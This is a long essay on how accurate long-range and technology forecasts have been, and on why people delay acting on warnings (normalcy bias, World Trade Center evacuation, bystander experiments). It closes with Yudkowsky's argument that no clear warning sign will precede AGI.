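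Predictions of disaster have also failed. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by predicting that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. According to the programmer Dan Luu, who reviewed the records of many forecasters, Ehrlich changed "1970s" to "1970s and 1980s" in a later edition, published an even gloomier book in 1990, and eventually denied that he had made predictions at all. Famines did kill very large numbers of people in those decades, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but not on the scale he predicted, and the world's death rate fell.

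### What anecdotes leave out

People remember each of these stories because somebody was badly wrong, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often people are wrong. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked into forecasts reaching ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he wrote that most of the arguments he had seen about whether such forecasting is feasible were purely anecdotal. People who thought it feasible listed successful forecasts, and people who thought it hopeless listed failed ones.

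Many old forecasts are also too vague to judge, so forecasters could claim credit for almost any outcome. One from 1964 predicted "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it did well only on intelligence tests, or if it beat people at chess.

Another problem is that a precise forecast can be wrong but still useful. A 1980 forecast put world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and a 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide at 380 parts per million in the same year. The true figures were about 6.1 billion and 370. Strictly speaking, both forecasts were wrong, but either was close enough for a government to plan around. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and that hardly anyone recorded what an ordinary educated person would have predicted at the time. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether an accurate forecast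 took skill.

### The Year 2000 problem

Some apparent false alarms may be dangers that people dealt with. John Vanston, who ran a forecasting firm in Texas, wrote that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision-makers act to prevent the predicted outcome. This is an example of the preparedness paradox, in which successful precautions seem unnecessary because the disaster never happened. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) therefore proposes judging a forecast by whether it led to better decisions than people would have made without it. That is the right standard, but applying it requires estimating what would have happened without the forecast.

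The Year 2000 problem shows how difficult the comparison is. For decades, programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so 1965 was "65". In 1999, a program calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would subtract 65 from 99 and correctly get 34, but in 2000 it would subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Engineers warned that errors like this could disrupt banks, power grids and hospitals, and some commentators predicted social collapse. Governments and companies spent, by common estimates, $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

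People who think the Y2K repairs prevented serious harm point to the failures that got through. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Sceptics, who think the danger was mostly imaginary, point to Italy, Russia and South Korea, which prepared later or spent much less and also had little trouble. This is their best evidence because it is close to a natural experiment, though an imperfect one. Some of those countries depended less on old software, and late starters could use corrected versions that suppliers had already produced for customers elsewhere.

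Engineers could set a computer's clock forward to 2000 and watch what its programs did, so the claim that unrepaired software would make errors did not depend on how New Year's Day went. The claim that those errors would have spread into a general breakdown did depend on it, and remains doubtful. The faults were real, but that does not show that every repair was worth its price, since an organisation could have fixed its payroll system and left a minor one to fail.

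Ehrlich can't use the same defence, at least for what he wrote. Improved wheat and rice prevented a great deal of hunger, but he had said the deaths would come whatever emergency programmes people started, so the success of those crops counts against him. Anyone who says a warning prevented a disaster should be able to name what people did because of the warning and explain how their actions changed the result.

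### Scoring whole lists

One way to avoid selective memory is to score every prediction in a complete list. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) did this for predictions made by Americans in that period. Fewer than half had come true or were on their way to coming true. Predictions of no change were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. The absurdity heuristic implies that predictions of no change should be much more accurate, so this sample doesn't support it.

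A more famous list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, which named a hundred innovations "very likely" before the century ended. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges rate each one on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". An item counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", meaning a good prediction that had come true. About 45 per cent met this standard, according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. The best-rated items included the pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes. The worst included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Andy Hines, a futurist who writes the blog Hinesight, later rated the list himself and got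 much the same result.

Kahn and Wiener were better at judging what might happen than how likely it was. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on the list. To check how literally to take this, Muehlhauser used the book's second list, of "less likely" innovations, which they rated as even bets "give or take a factor of five", or somewhere between 17 and 83 per cent. They must have thought the innovations on the main list more likely than that. If they expected nine in ten to happen and fewer than five in ten did, they were wildly overconfident.

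Accuracy varied by field. Albright found that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, far more than in any other field. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that someone in 1966 who projected the recent pace of change in transport, materials and medicines would have expected much more progress than occurred. Only electronics exceeded expectations. Some of Kahn and Wiener's ideas, such as automated grocery shops, were technically feasible by the 1990s, but people didn't want them.

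In 2022 Holden Karnofsky commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions of three writers, Isaac Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Critics had told him that the poor record of futurists undermined his claims about AI, so he had an interest in the result. To avoid choosing writers because their predictions had come true, he chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, who were famous for their stories. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, ignored their fiction, and marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The table gives the results reported in Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* for forecasts looking at least thirty years ahead, excluding the ambiguous ones.

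| | All predictions | What technology could do | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Asimov** | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| **Clarke** | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| **Heinlein** | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground. Heinlein made contradictory predictions about whether there would be a cure for the common cold.

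Karnofsky calls the record "fine", which overrates Heinlein's. The figures also depend on how ambiguous predictions are scored. If they count as misses, Asimov falls to 35 per cent, Clarke to 40 and Heinlein to 28. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled in the author's average. It also had to guess, decades later, how surprising each prediction had been when it was made.

Even so, the figures are relevant to Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that doubters would have done better to say "I don't know". Of the three writers' 62 difficult predictions, 25 (40 per cent) came true. Someone who gave each prediction a 1 per cent chance would have scored much worse than someone who gave each a 50 per cent chance. But "difficult" here means ahead of the trend or oddly detailed, and many of these forecasts would have seemed bold rather than absurd.

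Luu's results are much harsher. He took his futurists from a list on Wikipedia and marked their predictions as written. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor known for predicting ever faster technological growth, scored 7 per cent, the physicist Michio Kaku 3 per cent and Patrick Dixon 10 per cent. Luu could not mark several others because their predictions were too vague or concerned dates too far off. At rates like these, giving each prediction a 1 per cent chance of coming true would be more accurate than giving it a 50 per cent chance.

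Kurzweil's score depends heavily on who marks his predictions. A widely repeated claim is that 86 per cent of them were correct, but when Luu re-marked the list that an article cited in support of that claim, he got 7 per cent. Karnofsky relies on two other projects, which assessed predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Of those for 2009, about as many were true or "weakly true" as false or "weakly false". Of those for 2019, markers judged 52 per cent plainly false. Luu objects that counting "weakly true" as a success is rounding up. He is right if the question is whether a forecast was correct as stated, but a partly correct forecast may still have been useful.

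Forecasters' high scores also need scrutiny. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 of 23 public bets, mostly by betting against other people's dramatic claims. He bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and won by a month. Luu notes that Caplan's method can never predict a big change until it is already very likely.

These studies also disagree about expertise. Wise found that technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy. Luu found that the accurate forecasters, such as Microsoft's leaders in the 1990s, knew their subjects deeply, but he chose those people from memory and admits that this may bias the comparison. The best-designed evidence comes from politics. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, checked judgements that experts had made in 1988 and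 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. In a companion piece, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, they say the results undercut the common belief that forecasts always become less accurate the further ahead people predict. But they deliberately chose things that rarely change, so the study is a poor guide to sudden inventions.

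*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine possible influences on accuracy and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a significant effect. Forecasters were as likely to expect things too late as too early, whereas the stories about fusion would suggest that they usually expect things too early. Forecasts about computers and robots again did better than the rest, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

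Marking predictions by hand is slow, and Arb's project took about eight weeks. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer asked a language model to repeat part of the project on one article by Asimov. Ten of the predictions the model found matched ones Arb had found, and the model gave seven of those the same mark as Arb. This was a small pilot, and agreement with Arb doesn't show that Arb was right, but faster marking would let researchers cover far more forecasters than the handful they have studied so far.

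### Which past cases count?

Leaving aside the bets, the success rates above run from 3 to 80 per cent, and someone judging a new prediction has to decide which rate applies, a problem known as choosing a reference class. Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work could be grouped with other forecasts about computing, where Albright found 80 per cent success, or with Kurzweil's forecasts, as a bold claim by a well-known enthusiast. The forecast had not come true by Simon's deadline, but that is little evidence of which rate would have been the better starting point in 1965.

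Sceptics about catastrophes often judge a new warning by the record of all predictions of doom. People have forecast the end of the world for millennia, and it hasn't ended. This kind of record is a fair test for predictions of famine or currency collapse, because survivors can count the correct predictions as well as the false ones. It is a much weaker test for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to count a correct one. The many failed forecasts do show that people predict the end too readily, so a prediction alone is poor evidence, but they can't show that the risk is zero.

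Optimists prefer to compare new technologies with general-purpose technologies, which economists define as inventions that spread through most of the economy and make many others possible. The standard examples are steam power, electricity and the computer. But people call these general-purpose because they succeeded. A fair success rate would also have to include every technology that somebody once claimed would be general-purpose, such as Drexler's assemblers and atomic power, which some people expected to run everything. Nobody seems to have compiled that list, so the rate is unknown.

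A third choice is to count only forecasts backed by a worked-out mechanism. This removes a lot of rubbish. Buckminster Fuller, who popularised the geodesic dome, predicted that people would travel by radio because atoms, like radio waves, have frequencies. Szilard's chain reaction had a mechanism that a physicist could test, and it worked once he had the right element. But fusion power had a mechanism too, and Drexler published detailed calculations for his. A good mechanism shows that something may be physically possible, but it is a weaker guide to whether engineers can build it, when they will, or whether anyone will want to pay for it. No study has yet scored a complete list of forecasts with worked-out mechanisms.

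A narrower class of past predictions resembles the new case more closely but contains fewer examples. People who know the answer they want can usually find a class that gives it. One safeguard is to choose the relevant features before looking up the success rates, and then to try more than one class. If a prediction's starting probability is 5 per cent in one reasonable class and 40 per cent in another, a single confident figure would hide most of what is in dispute.

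## Do people carry on as normal when they are warned of danger?

Estimating a fair starting probability does little good if people ignore warnings regardless of the odds. In *Human System Responses to Disaster* (1986), a review of decades of disaster research, the sociologist Thomas Drabek reported that people first respond to a warning with disbelief. Researchers call this normalcy bias, the tendency to disbelieve or play down warnings of a disruption one has not experienced. They also describe an "abnormalcy bias", the tendency to underestimate how well victims will cope once the disaster comes.

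Other states of mind can look like normalcy bias. Suppose an official tells a woman who lives beside a river that it may flood tonight, and she stays at home. If she thinks it won't flood because it never has, she shows normalcy bias. If she accepts the forecast but expects the water to spare her own house, she shows optimism bias, which also affects how people judge familiar risks such as divorce. If the forecast frightens her so much that she refuses to think about it, she is in denial. If she believes it but prefers her current arrangements just because they are current, psychologists would call that status quo bias. She may also have decided that a night in a shelter with a sick child is worse than a small chance of minor flooding, which need not be a bias.

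Kunreuther and Meyer (2020) attribute poor preparation for rare disasters to several biases. Someone who knows only that the woman stayed at home can't tell which bias applies.

### The origin of the 80 per cent

Popular accounts often estimate how common normalcy bias is. The Survival Mom's *Normalcy Bias*, a page on an emergency preparation website, says that 80 per cent of people experience it in a real disaster and attributes the estimate to "research". An archived copy of Wikipedia's *Normalcy bias*, from 2014 or later, has no such figure. The current version gives about 80 per cent and cites io9's *The frozen calm of normalcy bias*, but that article says about 70 per cent and doesn't link the number to any study. The io9 article also says that 10 to 15 per cent of people act appropriately and another 10 to 15 per cent "freak out". Subtracting both groups leaves 70 to 80 per cent, which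 may be how the higher figure arose.

io9 lists *Time* magazine among its sources, and Ripley (2005), in *How to Get Out Alive*, had given nearly the same split there. She wrote that most people in a disaster do very little, and took the description "stunned and bewildered" from the psychologist John Leach's *Why people ‘freeze’ in an emergency* (2004). The idea is older still. The psychiatrist J. S. Tyhurst, who described the phases of people's reactions in *Individual Reactions to Community Disaster* (1951), estimated that a majority of victims are stunned and bewildered.

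So the figure probably began as a rough estimate of how many people are dazed when disaster strikes, and later writers presented it as the share who disbelieve warnings. A dazed person may know that the danger is real. In *Survival psychology*, Leach (2011) links freezing to working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold and use at one time. He and a colleague tested parachutists shortly before they jumped and found that both novices and experts could store and process less than on an ordinary day. Leach describes many people who froze, including passengers who sat still in a burning airliner at Manchester in 1985, but he gives no rate for disasters in general. Ripley reports a rate from a laboratory, where the psychologist Daniel Johnson asked people to perform basic but unfamiliar tasks under pressure. About 45 per cent stopped moving or speaking, often for 30 seconds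 or more.

None of this supports the 80 per cent figure, and some research contradicts it. *The influence of belief in disaster myths on first responders' decision-making* (Alkalai Tavori, Marciano and Adini, 2026) reports that disaster research has refuted the belief that much of the population becomes stunned or helpless. Some people do freeze, and some have died because of it, but nobody seems to have shown that most people freeze.

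### Delay in the World Trade Center

Researchers have an unusually large body of evidence about what people did in the first minutes of the attack of 11 September 2001. For the official federal investigation, Averill, Mileti and colleagues, in *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communication*, drew on 803 telephone interviews and 225 face-to-face interviews with survivors, five focus groups and more than 700 published accounts. According to Ripley's summary of some of the results, survivors waited six minutes on average before heading downstairs, some waited half an hour, and about 1,000 people took the time to shut down their computers.

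*The World Trade Center evacuation study* (Gershon, Magda and colleagues, 2011) surveyed 1,444 people who had left the towers and found the same average delay of six minutes. People took roughly five of those minutes to decide to leave. After deciding, 74 per cent did something else first, such as gathering belongings (40 per cent) or looking for friends and co-workers (33 per cent).

The same survey suggests that outright disbelief was uncommon, even though six minutes sounds like normalcy bias. Asked what they had thought at first, 49 per cent said that the event was serious and that they would have to leave immediately. Only 15 per cent had thought it so minor that they did not consider leaving. Those who judged it serious had nearly four times the odds of starting quickly, so a mistaken first impression did slow people down. But members of fire safety teams also started later than others,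 as did people with military, police or emergency experience. They are unlikely to have been naive about fire, and some presumably stayed to help.

Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, applied path analysis, a statistical method that estimates how factors influence one another along a chain, to the telephone interviews. They found that people who perceived more risk tended to wait longer before leaving, which is the opposite of what we would expect if people had waited mainly because they underestimated the danger. Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues (2015), in *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, report that the direct effect of perceived risk on delay was about zero in both towers. But people who perceived more risk also did more things before leaving (with coefficients of about 0.23 in one tower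 and 0.08 in the other), and those things took time.

The two studies' findings conflict, perhaps because the researchers asked different questions. Gershon and colleagues asked how serious the situation had seemed. The telephone interviewers asked whether people had believed that others were in danger of being killed, and someone who believed that might well have stayed to look for them.

A larger weakness of both studies is that they questioned only people who got out. Ripley cites the federal finding that at least 135 people who in theory had time and an open stairwell did not escape, and nobody could ask them what they had been thinking. Peacock, Averill and Kuligowski (2013), in *Analysis of Egress From the World Trade Center Towers*, examined where people were when the planes struck, but this doesn't show what they believed. The survivors also described their first thoughts long afterwards,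 knowing how the day had ended, and some may have remembered being more alarmed than they were.

### Staying at home in Hiroshima

A warning of heavy rain gives people hours to act, so shock is a weaker explanation for inaction. After a landslide killed 75 people in Hiroshima prefecture in 2014, the authorities campaigned to teach residents where to go. Ohtake (2021) reports in *Can nudges save lives?* that the share of residents who had checked their shelters and evacuation routes rose from 13.2 per cent in 2015 to 57.2 per cent in 2018, but only 0.74 per cent of people evacuated when heavy rains came that year.

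The gap between 57.2 and 0.74 per cent shows that knowing where to go was not enough to make most people evacuate. The other 99 per cent did not necessarily disbelieve the warnings, and Ohtake allows that some of them may have made a rational decision to stay. The rains killed more than a hundred of the prefecture's about 2.8 million people, and most homes were never in the path of a landslide. Staying was far more dangerous for a family below a steep slope than for one in a concrete block on flat ground, but a single evacuation rate counts them together.

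Ohtake also offers explanations that don't require disbelief. People may intend to leave when an official advisory comes, then put it off when it does. They may see a night in a shelter as a certain loss and prefer to risk a larger loss that might never happen. In a survey experiment, he and his colleagues showed Hiroshima residents different messages about a hypothetical storm. Two explained that people who evacuate prompt others to do the same, and residents who read them were more willing to leave. The messages gave no new facts about rain, so disbelief in the danger can't have been the only reason some people were unwilling to leave. But the experiment measured only intentions in an imagined storm, and people who had studied their evacuation routes presumably intended to use them too.

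### Checking before acting

Much of the delay in disasters comes from people asking others what is going on, which researchers call milling. Ripley cites a 2001 study by Drabek, which found that most people told to leave ahead of a hurricane or flood consulted four or more sources first, such as relatives, newscasters and officials. In the World Trade Center, at least 70 per cent of survivors talked to someone else before trying to leave.

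Milling is often sensible because most alarms are false. Before the attack, 26 per cent of the people in Gershon's survey had heard false fire alarms in their building at least once a month. Suppose a building has one false alarm a month and one dangerous fire every fifty years. When the bell rings, the odds are 600 to 1 against a dangerous fire. Asking a colleague whether she can smell smoke takes seconds and may change those odds greatly.

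io9 takes a less charitable view, that people keep asking until someone tells them everything is fine. One survivor's account fits this. Elia Zedeño, on the 73rd floor of the north tower, told Ripley that when she shouted "What's happening?" she wanted someone to shout back that everything was OK. A co-worker screamed at her to get out of the building. Even then she walked in circles looking for things to take with her, but she did leave. More generally, half the people in Gershon's survey gave "someone told me to leave" as a reason for going, and 40 per cent decided to leave because of information they had gathered. Whatever they hoped to hear, asking got many of them moving.

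Milling, or checking a warning with other people before acting, can still go wrong. The other people may be mistaken, as when announcements in the south tower of the World Trade Center told workers on 11 September 2001 that the trouble was in the other building and that they could return to their desks. People who heard an announcement had about one and a half times the odds of starting to leave late. Checking can also take too long. When two jumbo jets collided at Tenerife in 1977, passengers on one had at least a minute to get out before fire engulfed it, and dozens who had survived the impact stayed in their seats and died.

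### The myth of mass panic

Disaster researchers have repeatedly found that people mostly behave in an orderly way and help each other, unlike the crowds in films who scream and trample one another. In Gershon's survey, 96 per cent said they had acted calmly. People do panic, but Ripley writes that this happens only in rare conditions.

Alkalai Tavori and colleagues argue that expecting people to panic is dangerous. An official who expects a crowd to stampede may withhold a clear warning about a fire, leaving people less time to get out. This is plausible, but their review found little direct measurement of this effect. Of the 21 works it included, 13 were theoretical, and only one compared the choices of people who believed myths of this kind with those of people who did not.

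The finding also makes normalcy bias harder to diagnose. A calm crowd may be ignoring the danger or leaving in an orderly way, and a calm official may be sure there is no danger or afraid of causing a panic.

### Learning the odds from experience

Experiments suggest that people neglect rare dangers partly because they learn the odds from experience rather than from a description. In 2004 the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and colleagues offered people a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Some participants read a description of the odds, and 64 per cent of them chose the certain loss. Others had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons on a screen as often as they liked and watching the results. Only 28 per cent of this group chose the certain loss. They behaved as if the large loss were less likely than it was.

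Most participants had pressed the buttons only about fifteen times. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48 per cent chance (0.9⁷) of never seeing the large loss. Other researchers have since argued that these small samples explain much of the result, and that people need not be weighing the evidence badly. Even so, people can miss rare dangers in ordinary life, because a lifetime is a small sample too. If a town has a 1 per cent chance of a severe flood each year, a person who lives there for fifty years has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing one.

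People can't learn from experience how likely a technology is to cause a catastrophe if nobody has built it yet. They will have seen no such catastrophe whether the true probability is negligible or one in ten, so anyone who wants to tell these possibilities apart has to rely on arguments and descriptions.

### The opposite error

Descriptions can mislead people in the other direction. In 2001 the legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term probability neglect for the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be while disregarding how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, in which the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. When the threat was losing $20, which arouses less emotion, the amounts were $1 and $18. Sunstein also noted that many Americans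 refused to fly after the September 11 attacks, and that those who drove long distances instead put themselves at greater risk.

In a 2010 essay, the security expert Bruce Schneier criticised a related habit, worst-case thinking, which he described as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain. He objected that this considers only one side of a decision, because precautions have worst cases too. That spring, ash from an Icelandic volcano had closed much of Europe's airspace. Planes that flew through the ash might crash, but if they stayed on the ground, organs for transplant might arrive too late. People can therefore use worst-case thinking to defend either policy, depending on which disaster they imagine.

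His criticism applies to anyone who describes a terrible future at length without saying how probable it is. People can worry about an unlikely disaster without deserving that criticism. Isidor Rabi, for example, was alarmed by a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction but never treated it as a certainty.

The same person can neglect one danger and overreact to another. A man may ignore the risk of flooding from a river he has lived beside for thirty years, yet cancel a beach holiday after seeing a news report about sharks. Warnings about new technologies could lead to either error, because they describe the danger vividly but daily life seems to contradict them. We therefore can't use psychology to predict which error people will make about a new technology.

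### From minutes to decades

Little of the research on freezing should carry over to slow developments. A person with ten years to think about a technology doesn't have the parachutist's problem of a working memory that fails for a few minutes. The evidence is also less direct. People in the towers could see, hear and smell that something was wrong, from the smoke and the shaking floors, whereas most people's evidence about a future technology is what others say about it.

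Over decades, milling can go beyond asking colleagues to include commissioning research and running experiments, which are better ways of finding out about a danger. But a slow danger may never reach a point when it is obviously time to stop checking, and each further year of checking can seem as reasonable as the last.

When people cannot easily act on a warning, carrying on as normal also shows almost nothing about how likely they think the danger is. If an office worker believed the alarm, she could walk downstairs. But a nurse or a bus driver who comes to believe that a dangerous technology is twenty years away can do very little about it personally, and will probably go to work in the morning.

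The lesson about limited experience applies best to future technologies. *Normalcy bias*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies it to risks of human extinction. It argues that societies used to small hazards treat them as the worst that can happen, and gives the example of people who build on a flood plain once engineers have stopped the regular minor floods. Those floods would have reminded them that a large one could come. Quickly repairing a technology's minor faults could have the same effect. But although a record of small accidents doesn't limit how bad a future one could be, it also doesn't show that a large one is coming.

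### Normalcy bias as an accusation

People who worry about an unusual danger sometimes tell doubters they have normalcy bias. *[LINK] Normalcy bias*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, calls it "a useful bias to quote in discussions" of the site's subjects.

Normalcy bias is not an argument that a danger is real, because people also stay calm when nothing is wrong. Suppose that 90 per cent of people stay calm when a warning is true and 99 per cent when it is false. By Bayes' rule, seeing one calm person multiplies the odds of danger by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, which makes that person's calm very weak evidence of safety. If normalcy bias were so strong that everybody stayed calm in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and calm would be no evidence at all. Calm would be evidence of danger only if people were calmer when warnings are true than when they are false, and nobody claims that.

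The accusation is a legitimate reply to someone who says that a danger can't be serious because everyone is carrying on as usual, since people often do that at the start of real disasters. The reply removes a reason for feeling safe, but estimating the probability of the danger still requires other evidence. Likewise, accusing worried people of worst-case thinking can discredit their alarm as a sign of danger, but it can't show that the danger is unreal.

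Disaster studies give a skewed picture of how sensible it is to carry on as normal after a warning, because researchers mostly study delay in disasters that happened. They rarely interview the thousands of office workers who stayed at their desks through a false alarm and were right to. Including those cases would make staying put look much more sensible, but it would not show whether the next alarm is real.

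A better test of whether a calm person is biased is to ask what she would expect to see if the danger were real, and whether she has looked for it. If she can say only that nothing like it has ever happened, she may be biased. Fermi was calm about the chain reaction in early 1939, but he had set up an experiment that could have proved him wrong.

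## How do other people's reactions shape what we take seriously?

People who can't tell whether a danger is real often look at how others are reacting. That helps if the others know more, but they may be just as unsure. *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Latané and Darley, 1968) describes an experiment on this problem. The researchers piped white smoke through a vent into a small room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Some students were alone, some sat with two actors told to show no concern, and the rest sat in groups of three ordinary participants.

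Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reported the smoke, compared with 10 per cent of those sitting with the actors. Someone reported it in only three of the eight three-person groups (38 per cent), and only one of the 24 people in those groups did so within the first four minutes, before the room became unpleasant. The other five groups never reported it, even when the smoke made them cough.

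If three people each have a 75 per cent chance of reporting smoke and don't influence one another, the chance that all three stay silent is 0.25³, or about 1.6 per cent, so about 98 per cent of the groups should have reported it. The experiment was small, and 75 per cent may be too high for people on their own. But even if the true rate was 50 per cent, we would expect reports from seven of the eight groups.

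The students who stayed silent told Latané and Darley they had decided the smoke wasn't from a fire. Many thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning. Two, from different groups, suggested it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the other people in the room.

### How a calm room can mislead everyone in it

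One explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which each member of a group is privately worried but takes the others' calm as evidence of safety. Unlike normalcy bias, it occurs only in groups.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Chloe see smoke, and each privately thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a fire. Nobody wants to look frightened over nothing, so they all act calm while they try to find out more. Ann sees that the other two look calm. She assumes people are half as likely to look calm in a real fire as in a false alarm, so each calm face halves the odds she gives to a fire. After seeing two calm faces, she lowers her estimate from 20 per cent to about 6. Ben and Chloe reason the same way. All three are now less worried than when the smoke appeared, although nobody has learned anything more about the smoke, and they look even calmer as a result.

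Ann's arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong about why the others looked calm. Ben and Chloe were hiding their worry, and would have looked the same whether or not there was a fire. Their calm was therefore no evidence either way, and she should have stayed at 20 per cent. She would have learned more by asking them "Do you think that's smoke?" than she did by watching them, which is one reason milling often gets people moving.

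People in groups may also fail to act because each expects somebody else to, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In an earlier study, Latané and Darley found that people responded less to an emergency when they knew others were aware of it, even though the others couldn't see how they responded. Embarrassment in front of an audience can't easily explain that result, so more than one process probably keeps people from acting.

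The two explanations suggest different remedies. If a woman thinks a new technology is harmless because her colleagues seem unconcerned, learning that they are privately worried may change her mind. If she already thinks it is dangerous but assumes the government is dealing with it, she needs to find out whether that assumption is true.

### When the danger is obvious

Later research suggests that the effect is real but depends on the emergency. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined the results of studies since the 1960s, with more than 7,700 participants. On average, people were modestly less likely to help when others were present (a difference of about a third of a standard deviation). The difference was smaller in situations that people saw as dangerous. It was also smaller when the other bystanders were real participants rather than actors who did nothing,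 so the 10 per cent result is a poor guide to how people behave among ordinary strangers.

Later writers differ in how they describe the finding about danger. *Bystanders’ Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* says that danger made the bystander effect less pronounced. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further and states that the effect does not hold in violent or dangerous emergencies and can even reverse. The first description fits the average, while the second fits only some dangerous emergencies. In *The unresponsive bystander*, Fischer, Greitemeyer and colleagues (2006) had already suggested that danger can weaken the effect because people recognise a dangerous situation as an emergency faster and more clearly. They then have less need to judge the situation by other people's reactions.

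Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be helped?*, examined security camera footage of real public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa, and found that somebody stepped in to help in nine out of ten. Three or four people typically stepped in, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The footage came from city districts full of bars and nightclubs, and PsyPost's *Cross national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene* mentions that drink may have affected how some bystanders judged the risk.

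These results conflict with the laboratory research less than they seem to, because Philpot and colleagues measured whether anyone helped, while most laboratory studies measure whether a particular person does. Suppose 16 people watch a fight and each has a 14 per cent chance of stepping in. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one steps in is 1 − 0.86¹⁶, or about 91 per cent. So a crowd can raise the chance that somebody helps even while making each person less likely to. In the smoke experiment, however, a group of three was less likely to report the smoke than one person alone.

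An unfamiliar technology is more like the smoke than the street fight, because everyone can see a punch but people disagree about whether a new machine is dangerous. They therefore have more reason to look to one another. One person who steps in also achieves less than in a street fight. *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?* claims the camera studies show "conclusively" that getting bystanders to intervene is not the main problem in serious emergencies. That is too strong a conclusion to draw from street violence, where intervening does not always work either. When a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, bystanders protested repeatedly but could not stop him.

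### The argument that there will be no fire alarm

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky used the smoke experiment to argue that people were waiting for a signal about artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would never come. AGI means, roughly, a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. His argument goes like this:

1. When people hesitate over an ambiguous danger, they often believe they are unsure whether it is real. What actually holds them back is the fear of looking foolish.
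2. A fire alarm removes that fear by creating common knowledge. Everyone knows it is acceptable to leave, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.
3. People who say it is too early to work on the dangers of AGI are in effect waiting for an event that would do the same for AGI.
4. No such event will happen before AGI exists, because experts will be able to dispute every sign that it is close.
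5. So people who wait will probably wait until it is too late to help much, and they should start now despite feeling uncertain.

Yudkowsky's evidence for the first two steps is that people walk out when a fire alarm rings but hesitate when they see smoke coming from under a door, even though smoke is a better sign of fire. He could not recall ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a real fire. If people hesitated because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate more at the alarm.

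Yudkowsky supported the fourth step partly with history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. Fermi still doubted the chain reaction in 1939, and he built the first reactor in 1942. Yudkowsky argued that if the inventors could not tell how close they were, people with less knowledge had little chance. AI researchers also tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their work feels with today's tools, and work at the frontier of a field always feels hard.

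Milestones are also ambiguous. Some people once thought a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When a computer beat the champion, Yudkowsky thinks, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess well without it. A sceptic can likewise say of almost any achievement that it didn't require general intelligence.

He also described a conference where well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He took this as a sign that their confidence about the distant future didn't come from a worked-out model of progress. That is plausible, but people can struggle to name a precise limit on the spot even when they have good reasons for a general judgement.

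Yudkowsky suggested a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. They imagine that they think there is a 50 per cent chance of AGI within a certain number of years, and that everyone else on Earth agrees with them and thinks a particular precaution is right. If taking that precaution feels very different in the imagined case, he argued, their hesitation was never about the probability. But it could also feel different because many precautions work only if other people take them too, so it can be reasonable to be keener on one that everybody supports.

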